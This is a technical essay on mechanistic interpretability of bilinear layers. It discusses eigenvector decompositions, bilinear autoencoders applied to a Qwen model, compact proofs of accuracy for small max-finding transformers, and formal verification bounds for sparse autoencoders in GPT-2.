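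Suppose an output is (a·x)² + (b·x)², with a = (1, 0) and b = (0.6, 0.8). The eigenvectors are the sum and difference of a and b, scaled to length one, and their eigenvalues are 1.6 and 0.4. The top eigenvector lies midway between the two features, about 27 degrees from each. Keeping only this eigenvector gives an output of 1.28 on either feature alone, close to the true 1.36. The approximation is good, but it shows a single blended feature where the layer has two.

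Pearce and colleagues expect orthogonality to limit how interpretable the eigenvectors are when the spectrum has many large eigenvalues. They also don't claim that each eigenvector has a single meaning. They suggest applying sparse dictionary learning, the family of methods that includes SAEs, to the layer's weights instead.

For a single output, the number of features can be ambiguous, as well as the choice of eigenvectors. If three unit-length features lie in a plane at 120 degrees to each other, their squared projections sum to 1.5‖x‖² for any input x in that plane. Two perpendicular unit-length features, each weighted by 1.5, give the same function, so analyzing this output alone cannot reveal which set the network learned.

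A second output can resolve the ambiguity if it uses the same features in different proportions. Let the columns of W be the features, and let

Q₁ = WWᵀ and Q₂ = WDWᵀ,

where the diagonal matrix D holds each feature's strength in the second output relative to the first. If the features are linearly independent and span the input space, then Q₂Q₁⁻¹ = WDW⁻¹, and the eigenvectors of this matrix are the features themselves. With (a·x)² + 2(b·x)² as the second output, we recover a and b exactly. The method needs all the entries of D to differ, and it fails if there are more features than input dimensions, as interpretability researchers expect in language models.

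The two outliers of the not-good feature combine into a single product of two projections, (a·x)(b·x), up to scale. A product of two different linear factors determines those factors up to order and scale, so a and b are as well defined as the eigenvectors, which are close to their sum and difference. They also fit the circuit's AND-like behaviour better. The plane spanned by the eigenvectors is faithful to the computation, but the eigenvectors themselves are a poor choice of axes for identifying the two inputs it combines.

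### Dropping orthogonality and low rank

Bilinear autoencoders are the main alternative that keeps the algebra of quadratic forms. In *Finding Manifolds With Bilinear Autoencoders*, Dooms and Gauderis (2025) argue that low-rank descriptions are often too restrictive because a network's activations typically span all the available dimensions. They instead adapt the SAE to reconstruct the matrix xxᵀ, which contains every product of two entries of the activation vector x.

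Each latent, or learned unit, has a symmetric matrix Wᵢ and takes the value

zᵢ = xᵀWᵢx,

so it has the same form as an output of a bilinear layer. The reconstruction is Σᵢ zᵢWᵢ. Matrices of different latents can overlap, and each can have any rank. To avoid writing out xxᵀ during training, Dooms and Gauderis expand the squared error into

zᵀKz − 2‖z‖² + ‖x‖⁴,

where K contains the inner products between the latents' matrices. They also propose a loss that averages the error over every initial stretch of the list of latents. This puts the most important latents first, so cutting the list short still leaves a good reconstruction.

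*Bilinear autoencoders find interpretable manifolds* (Dooms, Wiggins and colleagues, 2026) applied the method to the activations of the 0.8-billion-parameter Qwen 3.5 and compared three kinds of latent. An "atomic" latent is a single square (or, in the paper's code, a product of two projections, which can have two eigenvalues). A "composite" latent is a sparse mixture of about 16 of these on average, and a "quadratic" latent is an unrestricted mixture.

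Quadratic latents gave the lowest reconstruction error in every layer tested, followed by composite and then atomic ones. This is partly expected, since atomic latents are a special case of composite ones, which are a special case of quadratic ones. In layer 18, five dimensions captured most composite latents well, but a long tail needed more. Most quadratic latents had full rank, which suggests that low rank doesn't emerge unless the training method imposes it.

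Some of the higher-rank latents have a recognisable geometry. One responds to the word "de" in names such as Catherine de' Medici, and its activations range from unrelated uses of "de" to the English "of" in Joan of Arc. A latent for points on a circle needs two eigenvectors with equal eigenvalues, and neither is meaningful on its own. If many concepts look like this, we should interpret subspaces instead of single eigenvectors. The finding concerns activations, though, and doesn't show that the interaction matrices of a bilinear layer have high rank.

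Dropping orthogonality doesn't make the parts unique either. Across autoencoders trained with different sparsity penalties, individual latents agreed by only 15–50%, although the spaces they spanned agreed by more than 90% when the penalties were similar. Dooms and colleagues conclude that finding the true decomposition may matter less than finding the most interpretable one at a competitive error.

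Their reconstruction error is an average over text, with no worst-case guarantee, and a useful one for all inputs is impossible at this size. The activations have 1,024 entries, so symmetric matrices of that width fill a space of 524,800 dimensions. All the reconstructions lie in a space of at most 8,192 dimensions, one per latent. By the formula for averages over a sphere, the part of xxᵀ inside that smaller space has an average squared norm of at most

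(2 × 8,192 + 1,024)/(1,024 × 1,026) ≈ 0.017

for random x of length one. Some inputs must therefore lose at least 98% of the squared norm, even if the reconstruction is excellent on text. The eigenvalue bound survives only inside each latent, where it limits how much truncating Wᵢ can change zᵢ.

### Proofs that use an interpretation

A more direct test of an interpretation is whether it helps to prove something about the model. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) made the main attempt at this in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*. They trained 151 small transformers, each with one attention head and no MLP, to output the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. The models averaged 99.92% accuracy over all 16.8 million possible inputs.

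The models work by attending more strongly to larger numbers and copying whatever they attend to. Gross and colleagues used this understanding to build 102 proof strategies. Each is a program that reads the weights and computes a guaranteed lower limit on accuracy. The length of a proof is the number of arithmetic operations the program performs.

| Proof strategy | Operations, about | Accuracy proved |
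|---|---|---|
| Run the model on every input | 2⁴⁷ | 99.9% |
| Check inputs with at most three different numbers | 2²⁵ | 95.3% |
| Also treat groups of small numbers together | 2²¹ | 70.2% |
| Also use a low-rank form of the attention matrix | 2²² | 67.5% |
| The same, but limit the remainder by singular values alone | 2²² | 28.4% |

The proof in the second row uses the fact that if one of these transformers is right on certain simpler sequences, it must be right on the full one. In the last two rows, the proof replaces a matrix with its leading singular component and assumes the worst case for the rest, much as the eigenvalue bound does for a truncation. The tighter version bounds the differences between entries in the same matrix row, which are what matter when the inputs are tokens. A bound over all vectors of a given length ignores the restriction to tokens and gives a much weaker guarantee.

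Shorter proofs required more understanding of the model, and more faithful understanding gave tighter bounds. The largest singular value of the attention matrix was about 7,800 and the second about 13. Among proofs of the same kind, models with a larger ratio between the two tended to have tighter bounds, but even in the group where this relationship was clearest, the ratio explained only 41% of the variation in tightness.

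Gross and colleagues call the main obstacle "compounding structureless errors". The attention matrix is a product of four smaller matrices. Approximating the product by one component leaves a small error. Approximating each factor separately also leaves small errors, but how they interact is unknown, so a proof has to allow for the worst possible combination. The resulting error bound was orders of magnitude larger than the true error, which made the accuracy guarantee worthless.

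The bulk of a bilinear spectrum is a similar remainder, in that it resembles a random matrix and its effect may have no short explanation. For one output of one layer, though, errors do not compound, because an eigendecomposition gives the exact worst-case error even when the bulk has no structure. The only problem in that case is that this error may be large.

Errors start to compound when another layer combines many outputs. For the not-good feature, the estimated worst-case error was 83 on RMSNorm inputs, and the typical error on random inputs was 2.6. Suppose the next layer sums 512 such outputs, with weights of ±1/√512 and independent bulks. Adding their separate worst cases gives an upper bound of about 1,880, while the typical error is still 2.6. Combining the 512 interaction matrices before decomposing gives a worst case of about 83. This is analogous to multiplying out the attention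 matrix, and it works because the sum is still quadratic. If the next layer multiplies two such sums, the output has degree four, and no eigendecomposition gives its exact worst case.

Gross and colleagues suggest replacing worst-case proofs with heuristic guarantees about typical behaviour. For bilinear networks, the tensor similarity of Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues could partly serve as such a guarantee.

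### Guarantees for larger models

Ayonrinde and Jaburi rate compact proofs favourably because the method tests both how accurate and how simple an explanation is. They note that, as of 2025, nobody knew how to get informative bounds for much larger models. Work since then has mostly provided weaker guarantees for larger networks. In *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, for example, Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026) search vision models for circuits with provable guarantees.

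In *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ladner and Althoff (2026) study language models' SAEs and transcoders, which are sparse networks trained to imitate an MLP layer. They construct a region around the activations for a given sentence that covers variants with synonyms. They then use a verification program to compute an upper bound on the difference between the original layer and its replacement anywhere in that region. In GPT-2, the bounds were substantial in every layer and grew with depth. Attacks found real errors that also grew with depth, so loose verification wasn't the only cause.

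These guarantees cover inputs near one sentence, whereas the eigenvalue bound covers every input of a given length. Their errors also compound across layers. Ladner and Althoff verify each layer separately and hope to chain the results, but for the SAE at layer 6, the verified region is about five times too small to contain the possible outputs of the previous layers.

Ladner and Althoff's retraining experiment shows that a small error doesn't guarantee a stable interpretation. Adding the verifier's error bound to the layer-6 SAE's training loss reduced that bound by about 90%, but only two or three of the 20 strongest features provably remained among the strongest across the region. They attribute this to GPT-2 itself, which changes its predicted next token on 21% of paraphrases that replace a single word. If the model's computation changes that easily, a faithful description of it must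 change too.
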